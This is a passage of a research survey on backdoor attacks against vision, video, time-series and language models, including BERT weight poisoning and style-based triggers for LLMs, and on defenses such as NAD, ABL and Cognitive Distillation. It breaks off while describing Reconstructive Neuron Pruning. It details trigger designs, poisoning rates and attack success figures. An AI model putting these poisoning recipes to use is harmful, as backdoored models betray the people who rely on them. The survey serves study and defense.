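In December 2025, Zhang, Sun and colleagues attacked SAM2 and four related video segmentation models in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*. The user marks an object with a point, a box or a full outline, and the model traces that object through the video. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model returns an empty outline. The attack success rate is the share of frames with an empty outline.

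Ordinary data poisoning almost completely failed. Zhang and colleagues added image triggers to 5% of the training data and labeled those examples with empty outlines. On DAVIS, a set of 150 videos, none of the four triggers succeeded more than 4.0% of the time when the user marked the object with a point. Even a clean model returned an empty outline in 2.1% of frames. When the user marked the object with a box or a full outline, the success rate was zero.

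To find out why, they measured how a clean frame and its triggered copy would each change the weights of the encoder, the part of the network that turns a frame into features. They compared the directions of the two changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. Under ordinary poisoning, the average was just under 0.3. Both frames changed the encoder's weights in similar directions, so it never learned to tell them apart. The user's mark also kept drawing the model's attention to the real object.

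Their own attack first trains the network's encoder to give every triggered frame the features of one fixed image, then separately trains the decoder to turn those features into an empty outline. The average similarity fell to −0.21. On DAVIS, the best version succeeded 95.3% of the time with a point, 94.1% with a box and 66.1% with a full outline. In a test with a different trigger, leaving out the first stage cut the success rate for points to 3.9%.

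This attack requires control of the training, because it depends on specially written loss functions. The failure of ordinary poisoning is more relevant to an attacker who can only supply data. That result isn't conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate only for their own attack, and ordinary poisoning might have worked at a higher rate.

They also say that the attack largely preserves clean performance. That is true compared with the other poisoned models, but less so compared with a clean one. When the mark was a point, a standard score that combines overlap and outline accuracy fell from 0.526 for the clean model to 0.411 for the attacked one.

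In *BadAction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured their attack's side effects in a similar way. They attacked an interactive generator, in which the user steers a camera through a scene as the model generates it. The trigger is a fixed sequence of four camera movements, after which the picture freezes and further commands have no effect. The attacker controls both the data and the fine-tuning, then publishes the model for others to download.

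Wu and colleagues poisoned 37.5% of 100 training clips by freezing the frames after the trigger. They counted a generated video as frozen if its frames changed no more than those in the most static of 100 normal videos. The attack succeeded 91.0% of the time by this measure and 89.6% of the time as judged by ten volunteers. The trigger is a sequence of ordinary movements (straight, left, straight, right), so a user might also set it off by accident.

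Video quality on inputs without the trigger got much worse by the main measure, although the paper describes normal behavior as preserved. Fréchet video distance, which is lower for more realistic videos, rose from 345.7 to 759.1. Most rival attacks did even worse. A user who compared the published model with the original would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Attackers who only supply data

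The attacker in *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) has much less control. The target is a driving system in which a video "world model" predicts the next few frames from the car's front camera, and an action module uses the world model's internal features to plan the car's path. The attacker can add a few altered clips to the world model's fine-tuning data, but can't change the training, the action module or the paths that module learns from.

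Each clip has four input frames and four that the model must predict. Shuai and colleagues added an oncoming delivery rider in yellow to the input frames and left the other four unchanged, with no rider. The model learns to predict that such riders will disappear, so the action module plans as if the road were empty.

They measured the failure at both stages, and included a model fine-tuned only on clean clips.

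| What happened when the rider appeared | Clean model | 2.5% of clips poisoned | 5% of clips poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider missing from all four predicted frames | 18.8% | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Planned path continued when the car should have yielded | 17.5% | 83.8% | 90.3% |
| Both | 12.5% | 70.0% | 86.2% |

The clean model provides a control, which the 2020 study lacked. This model sometimes lost the rider too, but at a 5% poisoning rate the poisoned clips account for more than 70 percentage points of each result. The backdoor also spread somewhat to similar objects, with both failures occurring together 24.6% of the time for a rider in blue and 31.4% for a yellow bicycle.

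Shuai and colleagues tested one driving system and one trigger, and they tried no defenses. They examined the system's planned paths without having a car follow them, so the results don't show how often the attack would cause a collision.

Whether the *BadDreamer* attack is clean-label depends on what counts as a label. The four frames to be predicted are genuine footage, but they no longer fit the frames before them. Anyone who watched all eight frames would see the rider vanish halfway through. A poisoned video in the 2020 attack still matches its label, because it shows someone putting on eye makeup.

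Later studies have also extended clean-label attacks to video tasks other than action recognition. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022) attacked replay detection. *Poison-Only and Targeted Backdoor Attack Against Visual Object Tracking* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2025) attacks trackers, which follow an object and draw a box around it in every frame. The attack poisons only the training data, using either false or correct labels. With false labels, the attacker moves the box to wherever the trigger is. With correct labels, the attacker places the trigger over the real object, so the correct box surrounds both and the model can learn to follow the trigger. The attacker can then change the size of the predicted box or steer its path.

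A search of work published up to December 2026 found no clean-label backdoor tests on video transformers, a newer kind of network that weighs how different parts of a clip relate to one another, or on video-language models, which can answer questions about a video. In the closest result, a trigger from Li and colleagues succeeded 97.8% to 99.9% of the time on a transformer called TimeSformer, but their attack used false labels. It is unclear whether the 2020 attack works on these designs.

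### Defenses

The same search found no defense built specifically for backdoors in video models. Researchers have mostly borrowed methods from image models. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* that defenses designed for classifying whole images don't automatically work for detection or segmentation.

The segmentation study supports that warning. Zhang and colleagues tried five defenses, and none lowered the attack's success rate by more than six percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data equal to 10% of the training set, the attack still succeeded 97.8% of the time with a point prompt. The spectral signatures defense, which had worked well against the 2020 attack, left a success rate of 97.9%. That defense would also be hard to use in their scenario, because the attacker publishes only the finished model and the defender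 never sees the training data.

Wu and colleagues tested two detectors made for image generators against the camera-movement trigger. With false alarms limited to 5%, T2IShield caught 50% of the triggered inputs and UFID caught 18%. Wu and colleagues call this a successful evasion, which is too strong for T2IShield, since it caught half. But T2IShield did worse than it had on the earlier image and text triggers, where it caught at least 85.9% of inputs, and neither detector examines camera movements.

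Wang and colleagues came closest to a defense designed for video. They gave general-purpose models several frames at once and told them that harmful content might unfold over time. With this instruction, GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 12% to 52%, and Qwen2.5-VL's from zero to 12%. Two specialized safety models detected none of the videos. GPT-4o also did better with more frames, detecting 2% of the videos from a single frame and 52% from 16. These results are old by late-2026 standards, and a current model might do much better.

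AdvIT, which detected the 2020 patch, was made for video, though to find adversarial examples rather than backdoors. It might also detect the trigger that is spread over time, unless that trigger is too faint, because both the trigger and the patch change independently of the movement in the scene. Li and colleagues didn't include AdvIT among their eight defenses.

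## Which other backdoor attacks did the group study?

Between 2020 and 2025, Xingjun Ma helped develop backdoor attacks on image classifiers, object trackers, crowd counters and time-series classifiers, and a defense that plants a backdoor in stolen models. Of these attacks, only the one on image classifiers was clean-label. Neither Yu-Gang Jiang nor Jingjing Chen worked on any of these projects. The wider group also planted several triggers at once and attacked language models, agents and robots.

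### Reflections as triggers

*Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), published in the same year as the video attack, presents Refool, an attack that uses reflections in glass as the trigger. The team chose reflections because they are common in photographs and so look less suspicious than a checkerboard. Yunfei Liu and Feng Lu of Beihang University in Beijing led the work, with Ma at Deakin and James Bailey at Melbourne. The paper lists no Fudan address.

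A photograph taken through glass mixes the scene x with a reflected picture x_R:

x_adv = x + x_R ⊗ k

The symbol ⊗ stands for convolution, which here dims, blurs or shifts the reflected picture, depending on k. Liu and colleagues used three physical models:

- **Both layers in focus.** Here k is a single number between 0.05 and 0.4. If k is 0.2, a scene pixel of 120 and a reflected pixel of 200 give 120 + 40 = 160.
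- **Reflection out of focus.** Here k is a Gaussian blur, because the camera focuses on the scene behind the glass.
- **Thick glass.** Light bounces off the pane more than once, so k produces two faint copies of the reflection, a few pixels apart.

Some photographs make better reflections than others. To find good ones, Liu and colleagues took 5,000 photographs from a public collection and gave them all the same starting score. In each round, they added the 200 highest-scoring photographs to training images as reflections and trained a model. They then added the same reflections to images from the other classes, and each photograph's new score was the number of times the model predicted the target class for images with that reflection. Photographs left out of the round got the median score, so they could still be picked later. The search found effective reflections within nine rounds.

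The group ran this search only on German traffic signs and reused the 200 photographs on four other datasets. An attacker can therefore prepare the trigger without the victim's data, unlike in the video attack. The attacker then adds reflections to some of the target class's training images. At test time, the attacker adds a reflection chosen at random from the same 200 to other images.

The table shows attack success rates on a ResNet-34 network with 20% of the target class altered. SIG, an earlier clean-label attack by some of the researchers behind the luminance video attack, uses faint wavy stripes as its trigger. The last column gives Refool's success rate after a defender ran reflection-removal software on the poisoned training images and retrained the model.

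| Dataset | Overall poisoning rate | Label-consistent attack | SIG | Refool | Refool after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German signs) | 3.16% | 78.0% | 73.3% | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| BelgiumTSC (Belgian signs) | 2.31% | 46.3% | 51.9% | 85.7% | 77.8% |
| CTSRD (Chinese signs) | 0.91% | 63.6% | 57.4% | 91.7% | 83.1% |
| PubFig (faces) | 0.57% | 78.7% | 69.0% | 81.3% | 68.4% |
| ImageNet, 12 classes | 3.27% | 55.4% | 63.8% | 82.1% | 36.9% |

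On GTSRB, 3.16% is about 150 images. Liu and colleagues used only 13 classes of that dataset, after removing all images less than 100 pixels high or wide. Refool lowered clean accuracy by less than three percentage points on every dataset.

Neither Refool nor SIG perturbs the images to make them harder to learn. Both triggers cover the whole image, like the 2026 checkerboard, which may be why they work without that step.

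The results on faces complicate Zhao and colleagues' claim that "strict conditions" made image attacks fail on video. The PubFig images measured 300 × 300 pixels and belonged to 60 classes, and the attacker altered only about 30 images. The label-consistent attack still succeeded 78.7% of the time, but it cut clean accuracy from 91.3% to 78.5%, so a victim might have rejected the model.

Refool withstood defenses better than the two earlier clean-label attacks. When the defender fine-tuned the last layer on clean GTSRB images, the label-consistent attack's success rate fell to 20% after one pass through the data, and SIG's fell to 25% after four. Refool's was still above 60% after 15. Pruning 60% of the neurons cut the label-consistent attack's success rate to 8.3%, and pruning 50% cut SIG's to 16.5%. Refool did much better than either until the defender had pruned 80%. Neural Cleanse missed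 Refool on all five datasets, which is unsurprising for a method that looks for unusually small patterns.

The removal test favors Refool because a defender who knows SIG's stripes can subtract them exactly, but has to estimate what lies behind a reflection. Removal cut the success rates of the two older attacks to 32% or less. It also worked fairly well against Refool on ImageNet, where the success rate fell to 36.9% on ResNet-34 and 28.1% on another network, DenseNet. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the natural noise in ImageNet photographs and suggest using stronger reflections, but didn't test this.

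They also didn't test the reflections on a clean model, so some of Refool's success may not depend on poisoning. They didn't test reflections from outside the chosen 200 either, so it is unclear how often an ordinary photograph taken through a window would set off the backdoor.

### Making a tracker lose its object

A visual object tracker follows an object that the user marks in the first frame, so it has no classes for an attack to confuse. In *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking*, Yiming Li, Haoxiang Zhong and colleagues (2022) attacked trackers that compare the marked object's features with those of the area being searched. Li and Zhong, of Tsinghua University, were the lead authors, and Ma took part from Fudan.

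The attack has no target class, and the attacker only wants the tracker to fail. Li and colleagues therefore measured success by how much the tracker's performance dropped when the trigger was present. One measure, precision, reflects how accurately the tracker finds the object's center. Another, AUC, reflects how well the predicted box overlaps the real one. (This AUC is not the detection score used for AdvIT.)

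They first tried adding a trigger to some training frames and reversing the labels that tell the tracker which boxes contain the object. This had little effect on SiamFC++, the newest tracker they tested, because frames with and without the trigger had almost the same features. Zhang and colleagues later found a similar problem when they tried to poison video segmentation models.

Their own attack changes the features directly. If b(x) is the list of features for an image x, and G(x) is the same image with the trigger, the attacker makes this distance as large as possible:

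‖b(x) − b(G(x))‖₁

The attacker does this for both the marked object and the search area, and alternates these updates with normal training so that the tracker still works on clean videos. The trigger is an ordinary black-and-white square that covers 1% of the search area. The attacker must control the training.

The table gives precision for SiamFC++ on OTB100, a set of 100 test videos.

| Tracker | No trigger | Trigger in first frame only | Trigger in first 10% of frames |
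|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.4% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| Backdoored with reversed labels | 79.7% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| Backdoored through its features | 84.0% | 25.5% | 16.3% |

The first row is a control that the 2020 video study lacked. The square hardly affects a clean tracker, so nearly all the drop in the last row comes from the backdoor. The attack was less stealthy on another tracker, SiamRPN++, where precision without the trigger fell from 84.4% to 78.9%.

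Li and colleagues also printed the trigger, stuck it on an iPad and on a person, and filmed both with a phone. The backdoored tracker drew boxes that were much too small, and by the end of the iPad video it was following the wrong object. Two videos are too few to establish how reliable the attack is outside the laboratory. Fine-tuning the tracker on clean data weakened the attack somewhat, but precision was still more than 40 percentage points lower with the trigger than without it.

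### Changing a crowd count

A crowd-counting model produces a density map, a grid the size of the photograph whose values add up to the estimated number of people. In *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2022) tried to make this total too low or too high. Most of the work came from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, and Ma contributed from Fudan.

The attacker picks a ratio ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the model should report a crowd of 500 as 100. Success means that the predicted count divided by the true count comes close to ρ. (The formula in the paper also divides by ρ, but the published figures make sense only without that step.)

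Sun and colleagues presented their attack as poison-label from the start, meaning that it uses false labels. To lower the count, the attacker deletes a random share of the marked heads from the training data. To raise it by less than a factor of two, the attacker adds false heads near the real ones. For larger increases, the attacker multiplies the density map by a factor ρ.

Small patches failed because a patch affects the density map only around itself. Sun and colleagues instead blended pictures of rain, snow or light over the whole photograph at 30% strength. Rain and snow worked better than light, probably because their scattered specks interfere with people's heads all over the picture.

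A counter called CSRNet came close to most of the target ratios on a set of Shanghai street scenes when rain was the trigger and 10% of the training images were poisoned. It reached 0.24 for a target of 0.2, 0.47 for 0.5, and 1.38 for 1.5, but only 2.54 for the largest target, 3. Four other counters reached between 0.16 and 0.59 for the target of 0.2. On photographs without rain, the backdoored CSRNet models stayed within about 3% of the true count on average.

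Rain also affects crowd counters without a backdoor. A clean CSRNet overestimated rainy crowds by 25%, so the attack with a target of 1.2, which reached 1.13, showed no effect beyond that of rain alone. The attacks with low targets clearly had an effect of their own.

Sun and colleagues also added rain to the training images without changing the head counts, the closest any of these later studies came to a clean-label test. The attack failed on all five counters, with ratios between 0.94 and 1.05. Training on the correctly labeled rainy images even reduced the error that rain normally causes in CSRNet. This doesn't rule out a clean-label attack on crowd counters, because Sun and colleagues didn't make the poisoned images harder to learn, a step the label-consistent attack includes.

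Pruning removed the backdoor only by making the model inaccurate on normal images. When the defender had pruned enough to bring the ratio on rainy images back to 0.95, the model overcounted people in normal ones by a factor of 1.83.

### Generated triggers for time series

*Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) covers attacks on sequences of measurements, such as heart traces. Zhao and colleagues had found video hard to attack partly because it has so many input values. Jiang, Ma and colleagues had the opposite problem, because a time series may contain only one value at each moment, which makes a fixed pattern easy to see. Ma was at Fudan, and the first author is Yujing Jiang of the University of Melbourne, not Yu-Gang Jiang.

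Their attack trains a small network, the generator, to produce a trigger for each series. The trigger can change each value by at most 10% of the series' range. The attacker first trains a classifier on clean data for 20 passes. The two networks then train in turns until the attack works well. The generator learns to make triggers that push the classifier toward the target class, and the classifier learns from the series with those triggers, falsely labeled as the target class. Jiang and colleagues describe the method as based on generative adversarial networks, but their training procedure has no second network that judges whether the results look real.

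They tested the attack on 39 combinations of 13 datasets and three types of classifier, poisoning 10% of the data each time. If the attacker supplies the classifier trained alongside the generator, the attack succeeds 100% of the time in 19 combinations and 98.2% of the time on average in the rest. If the attacker supplies only the poisoned data and the victim trains a new classifier, the average success rate is 81.6%, and clean accuracy drops by about five percentage points.

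The second figure is less impressive than it looks because a much simpler trigger, a constant electrical hum added to every series, averages about 74% across the same 39 results. Jiang and colleagues say their data-only attack beat the hum in every experiment, but the hum did slightly better in two. The generator's main advantages are that its triggers are fainter, at about 2% of the range on average, and harder to remove. Three defenses reduced its success rate by at most about nine percentage points, while two of the three reduced the hum's by 59 points or more.

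Jiang and colleagues list no success rates for clean classifiers, which the generated triggers might fool without any poisoning.

The group later moved from attacking time-series classifiers to attacking forecasting models. *BadTime* (2025) extends backdoor attacks to long-term forecasts, whereas earlier attacks covered at most 12 future steps.

### A backdoor against model thieves

Companies often let customers send images to a model and receive its predictions. A thief can send thousands of images, record the predictions and train a copy of the model on them. In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) proposed returning predictions that plant a backdoor in the copy. Yixu Wang and Ma both listed affiliations with Fudan and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

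The owner can't alter the thief's images, so the backdoor has to come entirely from the answers. Wang and colleagues replace the model's last layer with a "honeypot" layer H and repeat three steps 30 times:

1. They act out the theft by training a small "shadow" model on the honeypot layer's answers.
2. They compute a small square trigger δ that makes the shadow model predict the target class.
3. They adjust the honeypot layer so that it matches the original model F on normal images and predicts the target class when the trigger is present:

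minimize L(H(x), F(x)) + L(H(x + δ), y_target)

The second step uses signed gradients, much like the search for the video patch. Models trained to give similar answers tend to share adversarial weaknesses, so a copy can inherit the weakness without being trained on the trigger.

Wang and colleagues tried five ways of stealing a model on four image datasets, with 30,000 queries each. The trigger worked on the copies 57.0% to 92.4% of the time. On CIFAR-100, it succeeded 74% to 86% of the time on copies of the protected model, compared with at most 1.5% on copies of an unprotected one (presumably tested with the same trigger). On CIFAR-10, triggers larger than 6 × 6 pixels also began to fool the original, unpoisoned model.

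The owner can use the trigger to check whether a suspicious model is a copy. Wang and colleagues also say that it disrupts the copy, but this happens only on inputs that contain the trigger. Their claim that the method adds no security risk to the protected model is doubtful, because the honeypot layer is part of the service the owner runs and also responds to the trigger.

Thieves may have trouble finding or removing the backdoor. Cognitive Distillation, a detector that Ma helped develop, couldn't separate images with the trigger from clean ones on a CIFAR-10 copy. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, a repair method by Ma, Yu-Gang Jiang and others, left the backdoor's success rate high.

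### Text attacks from other Fudan groups

A team in Fudan's School of Computer Science that did not include Ma, Chen or Yu-Gang Jiang studied backdoors in language models. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021), the attacker publishes a poisoned copy of BERT, a language model that users fine-tune for their own tasks. Fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers, so it can erase a backdoor stored there. Li and colleagues therefore trained every layer to respond to the trigger, including the lower layers that fine-tuning barely changes. The trigger was a pair of rare word fragments, such as "cf" and "bb". Neither fragment activated the backdoor alone, which makes the trigger harder to find by testing words one at a time.

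They fine-tuned the poisoned models on movie reviews with a high learning rate, which tends to erase backdoors. The pair still succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the best earlier method and 8.9% for a clean model. At a lower learning rate, the earlier methods worked too. On one spam dataset, the pair reached a success rate of 91.2%.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues used writing style as the trigger in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (2022), which appears on the website of Fudan's system security laboratory. They objected that added trigger words distort a sentence's meaning and look odd. Their attacker uses a separate model to rewrite some training sentences in a chosen style, which spreads the trigger over the whole sentence. They tested three styles on three tasks and five types of model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate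 Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of toxic messages rewritten in very formal language and labeled as safe. A moderation system trained on these messages may then let through anything that sounds formal.

Style attacks raise the same doubt as the video patch. Shen, Jiang and colleagues argued in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language* (2022) that published success rates for style triggers are too high, because much of the success doesn't come from the backdoor. An unusual style can confuse a clean model too. Style triggers have nevertheless spread to attacks on models that generate text. One trigger in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) is a question phrased in the style of the Bible.

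### How the attacks relate to the clean-label setting

Like the video attack, the five projects that Ma worked on start from the problem that a standard backdoor method works poorly in a new setting. Refool, the crowd-counting attack and the time-series attack change the trigger, while the tracking attack keeps a plain square as its trigger and changes the training. HoneypotNet needs a trigger that still works in a thief's copy of the model, and ordinary backdoors often don't survive the copying.

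They differ in how much the attacker controls.

| Method | Inputs altered in training | Labels | Who trains the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refool | Target-class images | Correct | Victim |
| Tracking | Video frames | Not changed, but the loss is | Attacker |
| Crowd counting | Photographs | False head counts | Victim |
| Time series | Series from any class | False | Attacker or victim |
| HoneypotNet | None | Altered predictions | Thief, who is the victim here |

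HoneypotNet reverses the clean-label approach, since it leaves the inputs alone and changes only the labels.

None of these projects builds directly on the video attack. Liu and colleagues cite it as an example of a clean-label attack and argue that such attacks often need changes that visibly degrade the image. In the tracking study, Li and colleagues mention it mainly to explain why it wouldn't work on a tracker. Jiang and colleagues contrast video, which has many dimensions, with time series, which have few. HoneypotNet's trigger is the most similar to the 2020 patch, but Wang and colleagues credit earlier research on universal perturbations and don't cite the video paper.

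## What did the group's defenses take from its attacks?

Between 2021 and 2023, Xingjun Ma and regular co-authors published four defenses against backdoors. Only one, Neural Attention Distillation, clearly drew on an attack by the same researchers, the reflection attack Refool. They tested none of the four against the 2020 video attack. A fifth defense, from 2024, has a clearer link to an earlier attack, but that work is on time series.

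### A test of influence

Ma worked on all four defenses and most of the attacks, but shared authors don't prove that the attacks led to the defenses. Stronger evidence would be a defense paper that cites an attack as a reason for the work, tests the defense against it, or relies on measurements from the attack research. A mention in a list of earlier attacks isn't enough, because such lists name dozens of papers.

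### Neural Attention Distillation

In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tried to repair a model that already has a backdoor. The defender has the model and some clean images, usually 5% of the training data, but doesn't know the trigger. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the clean images. But these images hardly activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, so fine-tuning often leaves those neurons intact.

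Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the backdoored model. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean images. The other copy, the student, then trains on the same images while also learning to match where in each image the teacher's activity is strongest.

To compare the two, the defender computes an "attention map". A layer of the network produces many grids of numbers, called channels, and the map adds up their squares at each position:

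A(F) = Σ_c |F_c|²

If two channels have the values 3 and 1 at one position and 2 and 2 at another, the map shows 10 and 8. A plain sum would show 4 at both, so squaring emphasizes strong activations. The student minimizes

L_CE + β Σ_l ‖ A(F_T^l)/‖A(F_T^l)‖ − A(F_S^l)/‖A(F_S^l)‖ ‖

where L_CE is the usual classification loss, F_T^l and F_S^l are the teacher's and student's activity at layer l, and β sets how closely the maps must match. Dividing each map by its own length removes differences in overall strength. A larger β removes more of the backdoor but eventually ruins the model. At β = 50,000, more than half of the clean accuracy was gone.

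The defense depended on summing the channels. When Li and colleagues matched the channels one by one, a *BadNets* backdoor still succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% when they matched the summed maps. They suggest that summing helps because the trigger's effect is scattered across channels, and because the sum also lets training adjust backdoor neurons that clean images don't activate.

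The table shows attack success rates before and after three of the defenses the group compared. Fine-pruning removes the neurons that clean images activate least, then fine-tunes the model. Trojan uses a trigger computed from a trained network, and Blend mixes a faint random pattern into the image. The group tested Refool on German traffic signs and the other attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
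|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 100% | 17.2% | 99.7% | 4.8% |
| Trojan | 100% | 71.8% | 41.0% | 19.6% |
| Blend | 100% | 36.6% | 93.6% | 4.0% |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 99.2% | 75.1% | 29.9% | 9.2% |
| SIG (clean-label) | 99.9% | 9.2% | 74.3% | 2.5% |
| Refool (clean-label) | 95.2% | 14.4% | 63.5% | 3.2% |

NAD lowered average clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. It also needs a fair amount of clean data. When it had clean data equal to 1% of the training set instead of 5%, the attacks still succeeded 35.9% of the time on average.

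Refool clearly influenced the group's defense NAD. Li and colleagues tested NAD against Refool, and they cited the attack as evidence that fine-tuning and pruning can't fully remove newer backdoors, which was their reason for wanting a better method. The Refool team had measured this limitation in their own tests.

The new results partly undercut this motive, because ordinary fine-tuning reduced Refool's success rate to 14.4%. Fine-tuning was far less effective against the label-consistent attack, which came from outside the group. The Refool team had fine-tuned only the last layer, while Li and colleagues also cropped, flipped and partly masked the clean images at random. This may explain some of the difference between the two teams' fine-tuning results.

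One of their other figures for Refool looks doubtful. Mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images, supposedly cut Refool's success rate to 8.76% but left the other five attacks above 52%. Refool's figure under another defense, mode connectivity repair, is also 8.76%, so one of the two may be a copying error.

Outside researchers have found NAD less effective. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote that attacks still succeed at a "non-negligible" rate after NAD, and that it lowers accuracy. They were presenting a rival method, which they said reduced attack success by up to 94.85% compared with NAD. When the Pennsylvania State University team tried NAD on a video network, most of the backdoors survived.

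### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Later in 2021, Li and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning the backdoor in the first place. In Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), the defender trains a model without knowing which training examples are poisoned, or whether any are.

The method relies on models learning poisoned images faster than clean ones. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss. It always fell faster on the poisoned images, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. They argue that attackers can't easily avoid this, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes a weak attack. Two of the three slower attacks, SIG and feature collision, keep the correct labels. Feature collision alters images so that a network's features for them resemble those of another class.

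Clean images also reach a low loss eventually, so ABL widens the gap. For the first 20 passes, it replaces the loss ℓ of each example with

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ = 0.5

For an example with a loss of 0.8, the altered loss is also 0.8, and training lowers it as usual. For an example with a loss of 0.3, the altered loss is −0.3, and minimizing it raises the original loss. The loss on most clean images therefore stays around 0.5, while the loss on poisoned images falls so quickly that it ends up well below that. The defender then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss. In a test with *BadNets*, every image set aside was poisoned, compared with only 26% without the altered loss.

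After 60 more passes of normal training to restore accuracy, the last 20 passes minimize

(average loss on the other images) − (average loss on the isolated images)

The minus sign makes the model unlearn the isolated images. If the training set contains 5,000 poisoned images, the defender has isolated only 500, and the other 4,500 are still among the images treated as clean. Unlearning 500 can be enough because they all pair the same trigger with the same class. Against *BadNets*, unlearning cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 3.0%, whereas discarding the 500 images and training a new model left it at 100%.

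Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL lowered the average success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The highest remaining rate was 29.8%, for an attack that uses combinations of ordinary objects as its trigger. The clean-label attacks succeeded least often, with the label-consistent attack at 0% and SIG and feature collision below 0.1%.

These clean-label results offer limited reassurance. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10's training data with correct labels means altering all 5,000 images in the target class, but Turner and colleagues had planted a backdoor with as few as 75. Li and colleagues also tried a rate of 1%, or 500 images, at which the label-consistent attack succeeded 54.4% of the time without a defense and never with ABL. That test favored the defense because ABL isolated 500 images, the same number that were poisoned.

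### Did Refool's closing question lead to Anti-Backdoor Learning?

Liu and colleagues ended the Refool paper by asking whether training could be made robust to triggers like theirs. About a year later, Ma and a different set of co-authors presented a method that does roughly this, so the two papers seem directly linked.

The ABL paper gives little support for the idea that the group's defenses drew on its attacks. Li and colleagues called the question of training a clean model on poisoned data "so far overlooked", which would be odd if they had taken the question from a paper they cite. They also left Refool out of their ten attacks, although several of the same researchers had tested NAD against it that year. They listed Refool among the attacks that use false labels, although they had called it clean-label in the NAD paper.

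By the test above, Refool had a minor influence, more on the experiments than on the defense itself. They turned off random cropping and flipping when they trained the backdoored models, and cited Refool for the finding that these changes weaken attacks. They also cited it as one of the attacks that fine-pruning fails to stop.

"Anti-Backdoor Learning" (ABL) took more of its motive from Zhao and colleagues' 2021 study of class-wise patterns. It says the study's finding that clean models can have backdoors shows "the importance of anti-backdoor learning". Zhao had also led the video attack, so this is the closest connection between the video project and any of the four defenses. But the finding doesn't fit ABL's method very well, because ABL works by finding poisoned training examples, and when nobody planted the backdoor, the training data may contain none.

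Li and colleagues also used the 2021 study to explain why ABL did less well than some rival defenses against Blend and SIG. Both attacks mix the trigger into the background, they argued, and clean images can contain similar patterns. This may explain the result for Blend, which still succeeded 16.2% of the time against ABL on CIFAR-10. It's less convincing for SIG, which ABL almost eliminated on the same dataset.

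### Cognitive Distillation

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, looked for poisoned images by asking how little of an image a model needs to produce the same output. Their method, Cognitive Distillation, searches for a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It mixes the image x with a random color δ:

x_cp = m · x + (1 − m) · δ

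and minimizes

‖f(x) − f(x_cp)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β · TV(m)

The first term keeps the model's output the same, the second makes the mask small, and the third makes it smooth. The color that replaces the removed pixels changes at every step of the search. If it were always black, the search would discard pixels that were already black even when the model's output depended on them.

On a clean picture of a horse, the mask covers much of the horse, but on a poisoned image it is much smaller, even when the trigger covers the whole image. Huang and colleagues cut eight full-image triggers down to about 40% of the image in the training data. The attacks worked almost as well as before, and three worked slightly better, which confirmed that backdoors need only part of a large trigger.

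The defender adds up the mask values for each image and treats unusually low totals as suspicious. Over 12 attacks, three datasets and six network designs, the method had an average AUC of 96.5% on training images, where guessing would give 50%. The isolation step of ABL averaged 83.6%. For the label-consistent attack, the method's AUC was 98.8% on training images but 85.3% on test images.

They also applied the method to an unpoisoned dataset of celebrity faces. When a classifier could recognize someone's gender from very little of the picture, the person was unusually likely to have blond hair or heavy makeup. Other researchers had already found this bias in the dataset.

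This work mostly cites the group's attack papers as background. Huang and colleagues mention the attacks on object tracking and crowd counting in their first paragraph to show that backdoors threaten important systems, but they did not test either attack. They list the video attack among those that use adversarial perturbations to strengthen a trigger. Like the ABL team, they cite Refool to justify training without data augmentation.

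The technique closely resembles the 2021 search for class-wise patterns. Both learn a mask that mixes an image with something else, and both penalize the mask's size. Huang and colleagues cite the 2021 study but trace their idea to work by Ilyas and colleagues on useful and useless features in images. Neural Cleanse and several methods for explaining predictions also use similar masks, so the resemblance is weak evidence of influence.

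### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

Yu-Gang Jiang joined Ma for the fourth defense. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, returned to the problem of repairing a finished model, this time with only 500 clean images. The method has three steps:

1. **Unlearning.** The defender changes the weights to raise the loss on the clean images until the model does no better than guessing. The images contain no trigger, so the backdoor mostly survives.
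2. **Recovering.** The defender freezes the damaged weights θ̂ and gives each filter a multiplier between 0 and 1, starting at 1. The search then adjusts only the multipliers m to lower the loss on the same images: minimize L(f(x; m · θ̂), y).
3. **Pruning.** The defender goes back to the original model and removes the filters whose multipliers fell the most.

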